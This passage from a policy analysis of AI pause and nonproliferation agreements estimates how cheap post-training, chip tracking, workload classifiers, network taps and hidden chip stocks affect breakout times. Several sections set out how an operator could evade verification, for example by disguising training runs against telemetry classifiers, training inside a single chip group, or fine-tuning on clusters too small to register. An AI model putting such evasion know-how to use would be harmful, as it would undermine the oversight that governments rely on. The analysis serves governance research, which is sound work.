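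Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under those rules. It has only about 15 per cent of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but its memory is larger (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and faster. This makes it poorly suited to pretraining but well suited to generating rollouts. The American government restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has 141 gigabytes of memory.

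The H20's weakness in training was part of the case for selling it, but that argument was stronger when training was mostly pretraining. If most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run only generate rollouts, a developer can use H20s for the rollouts and save its scarcer chips for the updates. The H200 can do both jobs, as INTELLECT-3 showed. However, using inference chips for training leaves fewer to serve customers.

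Huawei's Ascend 910C raises a similar problem for anyone counting chips. By Rahman's figures, it has about 0.6 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, but it has 128 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's 384-chip system has the arithmetic speed of about 233 H100s and the memory of 614. An inspector who converts Huawei chips to H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed alone could therefore underestimate how useful they are for reinforcement learning. The size of the error depends on Huawei's software and on memory speed, so converting by memory is not reliable either.

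### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft would require governments to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives their combined speed as 15,840 trillion operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the draft's training cap in:

10^24 / (1.584 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

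No real training run keeps its chips at full speed, so the table also gives times at 40 per cent of peak, a good rate for pretraining, and at 3 per cent, the middle of the range estimated earlier for R1-Zero.

| Training | FLOP | Full speed | 40 per cent | 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's training cap | 10^24 | 2 years | 5 years | 67 years |
| MIRI's post-training limit | 10^23 | 73 days | 6 months | 6.7 years |
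| All of R1's post-training | 2 × 10^22 | 15 days | 37 days | 16 months |
| Fine-tuning V3-Base on finished examples | 3 to 4 × 10^21 | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 7 days | Does not apply |

The last column doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which involves no rollouts and so uses chips about as efficiently as pretraining.

The registration rule protects well against pretraining in a single small cluster. It protects less well against reinforcement learning, and that protection depends on the work staying inefficient. Senghaas and colleagues more than halved the time for each step by sending new weights to the rollout chips without waiting for unfinished answers. Improvements like this would let the same 16 chips do more. An H100 also runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who could use it throughout would halve all the times in the table.

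MIRI changed its definition of a cluster after Rahman's simulations found that someone could exceed the 10^24 cap with less than $2 million of hardware in clusters too small to require registration. The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on scattered hardware and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

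MIRI made the change with pretraining in mind, but it may matter even more for reinforcement learning. The old definition would have let an owner keep about 107 H20s without registering them, because each does so little arithmetic, while the new one allows only 13. The number falls from 26 to 10 for the Ascend 910C, and from 16 to 9 for the H200. Thirteen H20s would need about 600 days at full speed to reach the post-training limit.

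### Tracking chips, inspections and whistleblowers

The simplest response to these problems is to track the chips, whatever they are used for. Inspectors would record chips as they leave the factory, locate those already sold, and check that they all stay where their owners say they are. This would not reveal a reinforcement-learning run in a registered data centre, but it would limit how many chips anyone could use for one elsewhere. Tracking works equally well for rollouts and pretraining because it doesn't depend on telling them apart.

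Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Getting chips to report their own location would take longer because it requires better protection against tampering. Rahman rates chip tracking among the most effective measures against training spread across many sites, and thinks monitoring internet traffic is probably ineffective. The main uncertainty is how many chips a government could hide from the first count.

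Looking for the buildings is a weaker substitute, because a reinforcement learning run may use too few chips to stand out. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify an agreement. They suit frontier data centres, which are too large to hide, but R1's post-training used only 512 chips. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster would have drawn about 0.7 megawatts, less than many ordinary buildings and factories.

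Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more. With access to the software, they could look for the problem sets and scoring programs that a reinforcement-learning run uses, and the successive versions of the weights it produces. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could uncover the same things without new technology, and Scher and Thiergart point out that both methods have a strong record in other fields. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technical tools.

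MIRI is confident in whistleblowers partly because it has a large operation in mind. Secretly pretraining a frontier model on scattered hardware would take tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one. Repeating R1's post-training would involve far fewer chips and people, and would take only twelve days at DeepSeek's scale. An inspection that took a month to arrange would come after the run had ended, although records and staff would still be there. Nobody has tested how well inspections or whistleblower programmes would work against a project that small.

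### Classifying workloads

A monitor could also try to work out what chips are doing from physical signs such as power use. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors can verify, now or in the near future, how computing power is divided between training and inference. Two studies from 2026 support this for ordinary training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a program to recognise training runs. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time. They then disguised training runs in 20 ways and tested the program on disguises it hadn't seen. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised runs spread over several chips, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the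 hardest ones, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the program.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in an H200 chip's power cable with a probe that an inspector would own. The inspector would not have to trust readings that the operator could falsify, but would need physical access to the chip. From five-second recordings, their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It detected at least 99 per cent of training runs under three of the four disguises tested. Under the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule designed for that disguise.

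Both methods rely on the physical effects of changing a model's parameters. In a run like INTELLECT-3, they would have a good chance of recognising the 128 chips that did the updates. An inspector who checked 15 of the 480 chips at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that did updates. The other 352 would correctly register as inference. If the two groups were in different buildings, an inspector who visited just the rollout site would find only inference.

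Neither study lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of training it tested, so the accuracy figures may not apply to it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the clearest sign of training is the moment the chip updates the parameters, and every training recording they made included at least one update. INTELLECT-3's steps took about 1,500 seconds. If each step ended in a single update, a random five-second recording would include it only about once in 300 tries. The program might still detect the gradient calculations that lead up to an update, and an inspector could record for longer, but this needs testing. Prime Intellect has published its training software, so the experiment should not be difficult.

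False alarms would be a problem too. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the activity that wasn't training. At that rate, one check of 10,000 chips doing legitimate inference would produce about 300 false alarms. Inspectors could reduce these by waiting for repeated alarms or by demanding stronger evidence, though demanding stronger evidence would also mean missing more real training.

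In April 2026, before either study appeared, Ansari judged that workload classification could be deployed with cooperative operators but still needed engineering before it could be used against operators determined to evade it. The newer results are encouraging, but they don't show that it is ready for that second use. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-proof readings, which current chips don't guarantee, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

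Heavy inference at deployment is even harder to recognise, because a chip working on one 100-million-token answer does much the same work as a chip serving thousands of customers. Ansari finds no hardware measurement that directly corresponds to the number of tokens a model spends on reasoning. Physical measurements can therefore help enforce a ban on training, but they can't establish how long a model spent on a question or why someone asked it.

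### Data centres that can only run inference

An agreement could make training impractical instead of relying on monitors to recognise it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes refitting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. One way is to restrict traffic between groups of chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes replacing links that carry about 400 gigabytes a second with ones that carry about 100 megabytes a second, or imposing even lower limits.

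How much a bandwidth limit would slow reinforcement learning depends on where it is set. INTELLECT-2's weights travelled at about 74 megabytes a second, so a limit of 100 megabytes a second would not have slowed them. At 1 megabyte a second, the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for their test cluster, each transfer would have taken 17 hours. R1-Zero's weights take up about 671 gigabytes, and its training ran for 650 rounds. Sending the full weights to another group of chips in every round would take a total of about 50 days at 100 megabytes a second and nearly 14 years at 1 megabyte a second.

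Even a very low limit on traffic between groups of chips has no effect on a run that fits inside one group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 128 H800s could do all of R1's post-training in about 48 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that limits don't prevent small training runs within a group and may not work against reinforcement learning. They also warn that methods that train only a small fraction of the weights need less traffic, and they leave the full analysis of both problems to future work.

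A refit would therefore need a way to check what the chips compute as well as how much data they exchange. The leading proposal is a network tap, a device on the data centre's cables that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything passing through. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how this could protect business secrets, since the operator keeps the data and gives the inspectors only the fingerprints. Later, the inspectors pick a random sample of fingerprints, and the operator has to give the matching data to a secure system, which repeats the calculation. If an approved model doesn't reproduce the recorded answers, the chips were running something else.

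Comparing the answers recorded by a network tap with the approved model's output would expose rollouts from a model in training, because its weights no longer match the approved version. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes distinguishing inference from training and enforcing a list of approved models among the system's possible uses. The recordings could also show how many tokens a model wrote in response to a request, which power readings can't. But a run inside one group of chips might send very little data through the tap. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the recorded answers account for nearly all of the chips' working time.

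Taps have a practical advantage over new chips because governments could add them to existing data centres, as nacicankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

The full system doesn't exist yet. In a follow-up to *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that parts of the refit are in progress but more work is needed. *Fides*, which presents an open-source test version of the tap, reports that Amodo Design, the hardware firm building prototypes, graded most of the engineering tasks as not started or not on track. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's traffic limiter works, but it runs on the operator's own machines, and they say it is trivially easy to fool in its present form.

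Even after the refit is finished, developers could still take the shortcut of fine-tuning on an approved model's answers, because the tap would record only permitted inference. They could do the fine-tuning on a cluster too small to require registration. For V3-Base, it would take about a week on 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to find the cluster or hear about it from someone who worked there.

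## How these routes change breakout estimates

A government that abandoned an AI agreement would already have chips, published methods and at least one good model whose weights it could copy. An estimate of breakout time that divides the compute needed for a full pretraining run by the speed of the available training chips leaves out that model, and starting from it could save more time than adding tens of thousands of chips.

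### The basic calculation

The simplest estimate of breakout time is the length of one training run:

time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

Suppose a party has chips of any make with the combined computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, each of which has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days. Using 10^24 FLOP to post-train an existing model, at 15 per cent utilisation, takes about 8 days.

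These inputs are only illustrations, because nobody knows how much training a prohibited capability would need. The table varies them.

| Run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| Pretraining, 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| Post-training, 10^26 FLOP at 15 per cent | 21 years | 2.1 years | 77 days |
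| Post-training, 10^24 FLOP at 15 per cent | 77 days | 8 days | 19 hours |
| Post-training, 10^24 FLOP at 3 per cent | 1.1 years | 39 days | 4 days |

Post-training is a faster route than pretraining only when it uses relatively little compute. At 10^26 FLOP, roughly what Ord thinks xAI used for Grok 4, it would take longer than pretraining of the same size, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. That efficiency is hard to predict. R1-Zero's chips probably ran at about 3 per cent of their peak, and a party that raised this to 15 per cent would finish in a fifth of the time with the same chips.

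The shortest times in the table are unrealistic, because each round of reinforcement learning usually has to wait for the longest answer, however many chips a developer has. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes, so 1,000 rounds take at least 23 days. If the longest attempts run to a million tokens, as they may on long software tasks, 1,000 rounds take 230 days. Developers can cut this time by generating text faster or by learning from answers that are a few rounds old. Extra chips mostly let them attempt more problems in each round or run several versions of the training at once.

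### Existing models, inference chips and AI researchers

Model weights give a party a head start, much as a large stock of enriched uranium would have given Iran, but they are much harder to control. DeepSeek-V3's weights fit on one portable drive, and copying them leaves the original intact. A party that starts from DeepSeek's V4-Pro avoids about 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, or 28 days on 10,000 chips. Stolen weights from a leading American company could save most of a year. Inspectors can't tell which weights a government has by counting chips.

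Diverting a country's inference chips to training can also shorten the estimate. In the INTELLECT-3 run, nearly three-quarters of the chips only generated rollouts. Suppose a party has 10,000 training chips and adds 27,500 similar chips from its inference services, roughly matching those proportions. The 8-day post-training run would then take about 2 days, if the party could avoid waiting for long answers. Pretraining would gain less, because inference chips often lack the fast links it needs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading companies, so there are plenty of chips to divert.

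Counting inference chips by their arithmetic speed can understate how many rollouts they could generate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. These chips equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 1.8 million in memory size.

Some inference chips would be much less helpful. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which makes up about half of the company's expected output in 2026, is designed for processing prompts. According to Epoch AI, its memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the older 910C, which slows it down when generating long answers. Huawei has a faster version for generating answers, the 950DT, but Epoch AI expects the company to make only about 320,000 of them this year. An inspector therefore needs to know which chips a country has as well as how many.

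Help from AI is harder to put into the formula. Existing models can write training code and suggest experiments, but they don't make the chips run faster. Suppose a project would take twelve months, including eight spent waiting for training runs. If AI does the other four months of work ten times as fast, the project still takes 8.4 months. If it also chooses experiments well enough to halve the number of runs, the total falls to 4.4 months. The AI also needs chips to run on, which leaves fewer for the experiments.

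### Experiments, training tasks and weak base models

The basic formula covers only the final, successful run, which took less than half of the research computing budget at MiniMax and Z.ai. If the final run is a quarter of the total, the 8-day example becomes a month, or five months at 3 per cent utilisation. A party that copies a published recipe can skip many of the failures, so the correction should be larger for a new capability than for one that already exists.

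Reinforcement learning also needs tasks for the model to practise on and a way to score its attempts. Building these on the scale that DeepSeek did for V3.2 takes skilled people a long time but requires few chips, and a government could finish the work before breaking the agreement. Much of it would look like ordinary software development. The need for tasks therefore delays a government that decides to cheat on short notice much more than one that has planned for years.

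A weak base model could cause the longest delay. If reinforcement learning on the best available model levels off below the prohibited capability, the party has to pretrain a better base model. Its breakout time then rises from days or weeks to most of a year on 10,000 chips.

An average can hide this jump. Suppose an analyst sees a 30 per cent chance that post-training is enough, which would take one month, and a 70 per cent chance that the party needs a new base model, which would take eleven. The average is eight months, but a government that needs six months to respond would be too late in three cases out of ten. If an agreement is meant to guarantee time for a response, its designers should plan around the shorter time unless they have good evidence against it.

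### Running the finished model

An estimate of training time leaves out the chips needed to use the finished model, just as Iran's breakout time left out the work of building a bomb. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, like V3, 10,000 H100 equivalents are enough for a very large workforce. At 10 per cent utilisation, they perform 10^18 operations a second:

10^18 / (2 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 13 million tokens a second

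At 50 tokens a second each, that is about 270,000 copies of the model working at once. Memory limits would reduce the number. Ten thousand H100s have 800,000 gigabytes of memory, and the shared weights take up part of it. That leaves less than 3 gigabytes per copy, and copies working through long documents or large programs could easily need more.

A stronger model might also need more chips for each copy. If it had ten times as many active parameters, the same chips could run only 27,000 copies. If each task also took 100 times as many tokens, those 27,000 copies would complete about as many tasks as 270 copies would at the usual task length.

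Whether the need for chips to run a model delays a breakout depends on the capability the agreement prohibits. Someone who wants advice on making a weapon needs only one copy for a few days, but a government that wants to automate its AI research needs a great many copies, plus chips for experiments. It would then have to divide the chips that trained the model between running it and training the next one, so a small hidden project could have a dangerous model long before the project had much power.

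### Plan A's covert project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most developed analysis of a hidden AI programme. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. They let AI improve gradually, pause development in the mid-2030s when AI is at about the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

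Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace many of the rest through sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox similarly puts about 99 per cent of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could declare.

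The plan's covert project supplement, as quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents before allowing for later detection. One branch of the scenario gives the hidden project about 500,000 H100 equivalents, when the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. That is 0.25 per cent, so the branch is fairly optimistic by the supplement's figures.

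At 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100 equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in six days. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a group with the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The first figure is the time needed to repeat a training run of known size, while the second is the time a small, isolated group would need to overtake everyone else.

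Plan A expects a hidden project to progress slowly, mainly because computing power drives AI research and the project would have little of it. A comment on behalf of the team in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the project's compute at about one-thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. Because improved methods could leak to the project and chips could not, Plan A tries to restrict new methods and get most of its permitted progress from more chips. The project would also struggle to use the world's legal expert-level models for AI research, because monitors would watch what those models did. The team estimates a 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It considers the deal itself a weaker point, with about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

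A commenter in the same discussion says that the fictional company in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, used 4 × 10^28 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation to create its superintelligent model. By a rough calculation, this would take about eight and a half years on 500,000 H100 equivalents, less than three years on the supplement's median of 1.5 million, and about seventeen months on 1.5 per cent of 200 million chips. The conclusion that a covert project needs a decade therefore depends on how many chips it hides and how well it improves its methods. The AI Futures Project imagines a smaller hidden project, with 100,000 chips, making one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress over a decade under a full shutdown. One order of magnitude would cut the remaining work on 500,000 chips from eight and a half years to ten months.

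Chip wear could limit the project's total compute. Another commenter thinks most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If none of the 500,000 chips lasted longer and the project couldn't replace them, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation before failing, which is less than the commenter's total for the fictional company.

Existing weights could shorten the project's work much more. Plan A keeps the best legal models in data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. If an insider got a copy out anyway, the project would start with a model as good as the best legal ones and might need only more reinforcement learning. At 15 per cent utilisation, 500,000 chips could in about two weeks do as much reinforcement learning as Grok 4 reportedly received, although waiting for the model to generate long answers would probably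 make the run longer. The plan's long breakout time therefore depends at least as much on guarding weights as on finding chips.

That protection doesn't cover published weights, and Plan A requires companies to publish their research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the plan assumes new techniques won't make existing open models dangerous. The objection is serious because DeepSeek needed very little compute to turn V3 into R1, a much stronger model. The plan's main defence is that regulators would restrict research on dangerous techniques before anyone developed them.

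The review *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the plan but finds that the plan's case against covert projects relies on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute they need. The AI Futures Project acknowledges substantial uncertainty and says its team members had different intuitions about this part. Its 10 per cent estimate seems reasonable if the weights stay secure and new methods come slowly, but it would be too low if post-training a published model could provide most of the capability a covert project needs.

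Plan A does less to slow a government that breaks the agreement openly. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the growing stock of legal chips "dry tinder", because a government could quickly redirect them if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, the United States may have 5 billion H100 equivalents by 2032. By the formula, these could perform 4 × 10^28 FLOP in about seven hours, so chips would no longer limit the breakout. Plan A relies instead on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres.

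A shutdown that dismantled the chip industry would make an open breakout take longer, but it could make a covert one more valuable. The AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a government little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has millions, but might give it a large one in a world with almost no others.

### Setting limits by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, written ahead of a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would base the limits on breakout time. Governments would work out how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. They would then restrict models and chips until that time was at least two to three years.

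The proposal takes its approach from the Iran deal, but with a larger margin because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. It calls for a true breakout time of at least a year, and recommends aiming for three years and getting one over aiming for one year and getting four months. The limits could change. If someone published a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, for example, the authority might order companies to delete their best models and use weaker ones.

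This has a big advantage over a fixed cap on training operations, because it takes account of what a party already has. Turning the breakout formula around shows why that matters:

chips allowed = FLOP needed / (breakout time × peak speed × utilisation)

To keep a party two years from completing a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, an agreement could allow it at most about 4,000 H100 equivalents. If post-training a permitted model with 10^24 FLOP were enough, the limit would be 106. If a run the size of R1's were enough, at 3 per cent utilisation, the limit would be 11, fewer than the 16 that MIRI would let anyone own without registering them. No government could enforce a national limit that low, so where post-training with little compute is enough, an agreement has to restrict the models people can start from, as the proposal does.

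But deleting models might not push the starting point back far enough. The author thinks that AI could improve itself without human help in one to two years at the current pace, and that open models, which no one can take back, are only six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Together, these estimates imply that a team starting from the best open model and progressing as fast as today's leading companies would need about 18 to 32 months. Most of any additional delay would have to come from taking away chips.

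The safety margin is also too small to cover errors as large as those analysts have already made. Aiming for three years to be sure of one allows for a threefold error. Epoch AI's early count of the operations in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was probably 40 to 100 times too high, which would have made a breakout look harder than it was. Plausible values for utilisation alone differ by a factor of five.

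Combining self-improving AI and biological weapons in one definition creates another difficulty. A project to automate AI research needs many chips to do experiments and run the resulting systems, so restricting chips would slow it considerably. But AI help with a biological weapon might require only a little fine-tuning and a few chips. A single breakout target of two to three years would then either require very severe limits on everyone or hold for only one of the dangers.

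The limits would be hard to renegotiate each time the breakout estimate changed. Under the Iran deal, inspectors checked kilograms of enriched uranium and numbers of centrifuges, and nobody had to agree on a new breakout estimate first. An AI agreement could work the same way, with experts using breakout time to set a limit on chips and a list of permitted models. It would need a procedure for tightening both quickly when somebody found a better way to post-train an old model.

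### American and Chinese chip stocks

The two countries most likely to negotiate such an agreement have very different numbers of chips. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, from four sources:

| Source | H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
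| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese AI services would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since both methods involve a lot of guesswork.

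The world total was about 20 million, so China had access to about 14 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, but it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from every Chinese manufacturer except Huawei. Without those categories, ChinaTalk's count falls to about 6 per cent, so the two sources agree fairly well. Smuggled chips are the least certain part of China's domestic stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates them at 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

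Other measures make China look closer to the United States. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes a Chinese engineer who puts China's share of the world's computing capacity at 21 per cent and the United States' at 46 per cent. Those shares cover computing in general, so they are weak evidence of how fast either country could train an AI model.

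According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or at least 14 million H100 equivalents. Some of their chips are abroad. A breakout estimate should also exclude China's rented chips from its total, because the countries that host them could cut off access. That leaves about 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China, roughly an eighth of what the five American companies own.

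Both stocks have grown since then. 정 (2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, reports estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China would have access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later. The estimates assume that earlier trends continue, but the United States has since begun to require a licence for renting more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power abroad to a Chinese company. Without rented chips, the 2026 figure is about 3.5 million.

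China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. A shortage of fast memory and the weaker performance of each chip both limit Huawei's output.

The next table applies the breakout formula to a hidden 1 per cent of each country's early-2026 stock.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
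| Hidden H100 equivalents | 18,000 | 140,000 |
| Pretraining, 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent | 160 days | 21 days |
| Post-training, 10^24 FLOP at 15 per cent | 4 days | 13 hours |
| Copies of a V3-sized model at 50 tokens a second | 490,000 | 3.8 million |

A Chinese government that prepared carefully might hide far more than 1 per cent of its chips. The upper end of Plan A's range is 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power, which in early 2026 meant 280,000 H100 equivalents, or about a sixth of the chips inside China. These could complete the pretraining run in ten days. A cheating side also benefits from waiting, unless the agreement limits chip production. World AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If China's stock grew at that rate for one more year, a hidden 1 per cent of it could finish the same run in about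 50 days.

### Which side cheap post-training helps

One reading of these numbers is that post-training that takes little compute narrows the gap for the country with fewer chips. In the example with 1 per cent hidden, China would finish pretraining 140 days after the United States, but post-training less than four days after. If both had to wait 23 days for the model to write its longest answers, they would finish at about the same time.

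Several other facts support this reading. Good base models are public, many of them from Chinese companies. China has a large stock of H20s, which suit rollouts. Reinforcement learning also needs fewer chips in one place than pretraining, which helps a country with smaller data centres. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the Huawei site has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. On Ord's rough exchange rates, eight times as much reinforcement learning is equivalent to only about twice as much pretraining, so an American advantage in chips would help less if the Americans used it for reinforcement learning.

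The country with more chips may instead gain at least as much from these routes. It can read the same papers and download the same open models, and it has better closed models to start from. It can try more training methods at once, and it has enough compute for reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's, which is no longer a low-compute shortcut. Once it has a better model, it can run eight times as many copies or let each one think for longer. If the copies do useful AI research, its lead could grow.

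Events in November 2026 gave this reading some support. 정 reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to chips abroad. Z.ai was having trouble developing its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. If post-training that takes little compute had made the number of chips unimportant, losing rented chips should have mattered less. But the cause isn't certain, because American companies were also making it harder to train on their models' outputs, and Chinese companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train.

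Each reading is probably right about a different goal. If an agreement prohibits a fixed level of capability that post-training an existing model can reach, the smaller country's disadvantage almost disappears, because both countries could reach it before anyone responded. If a government breaks the agreement to gain a lasting lead over its rival, the number of chips still matters a lot, and the United States would have the advantage.

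China would have to hide about 8 per cent of its early-2026 chip stock to match the United States hiding 1 per cent of its own. Chinese inspectors would therefore need to account for a larger share of American chips than American inspectors would of Chinese chips to be equally sure that the other side could not train a model in secret.
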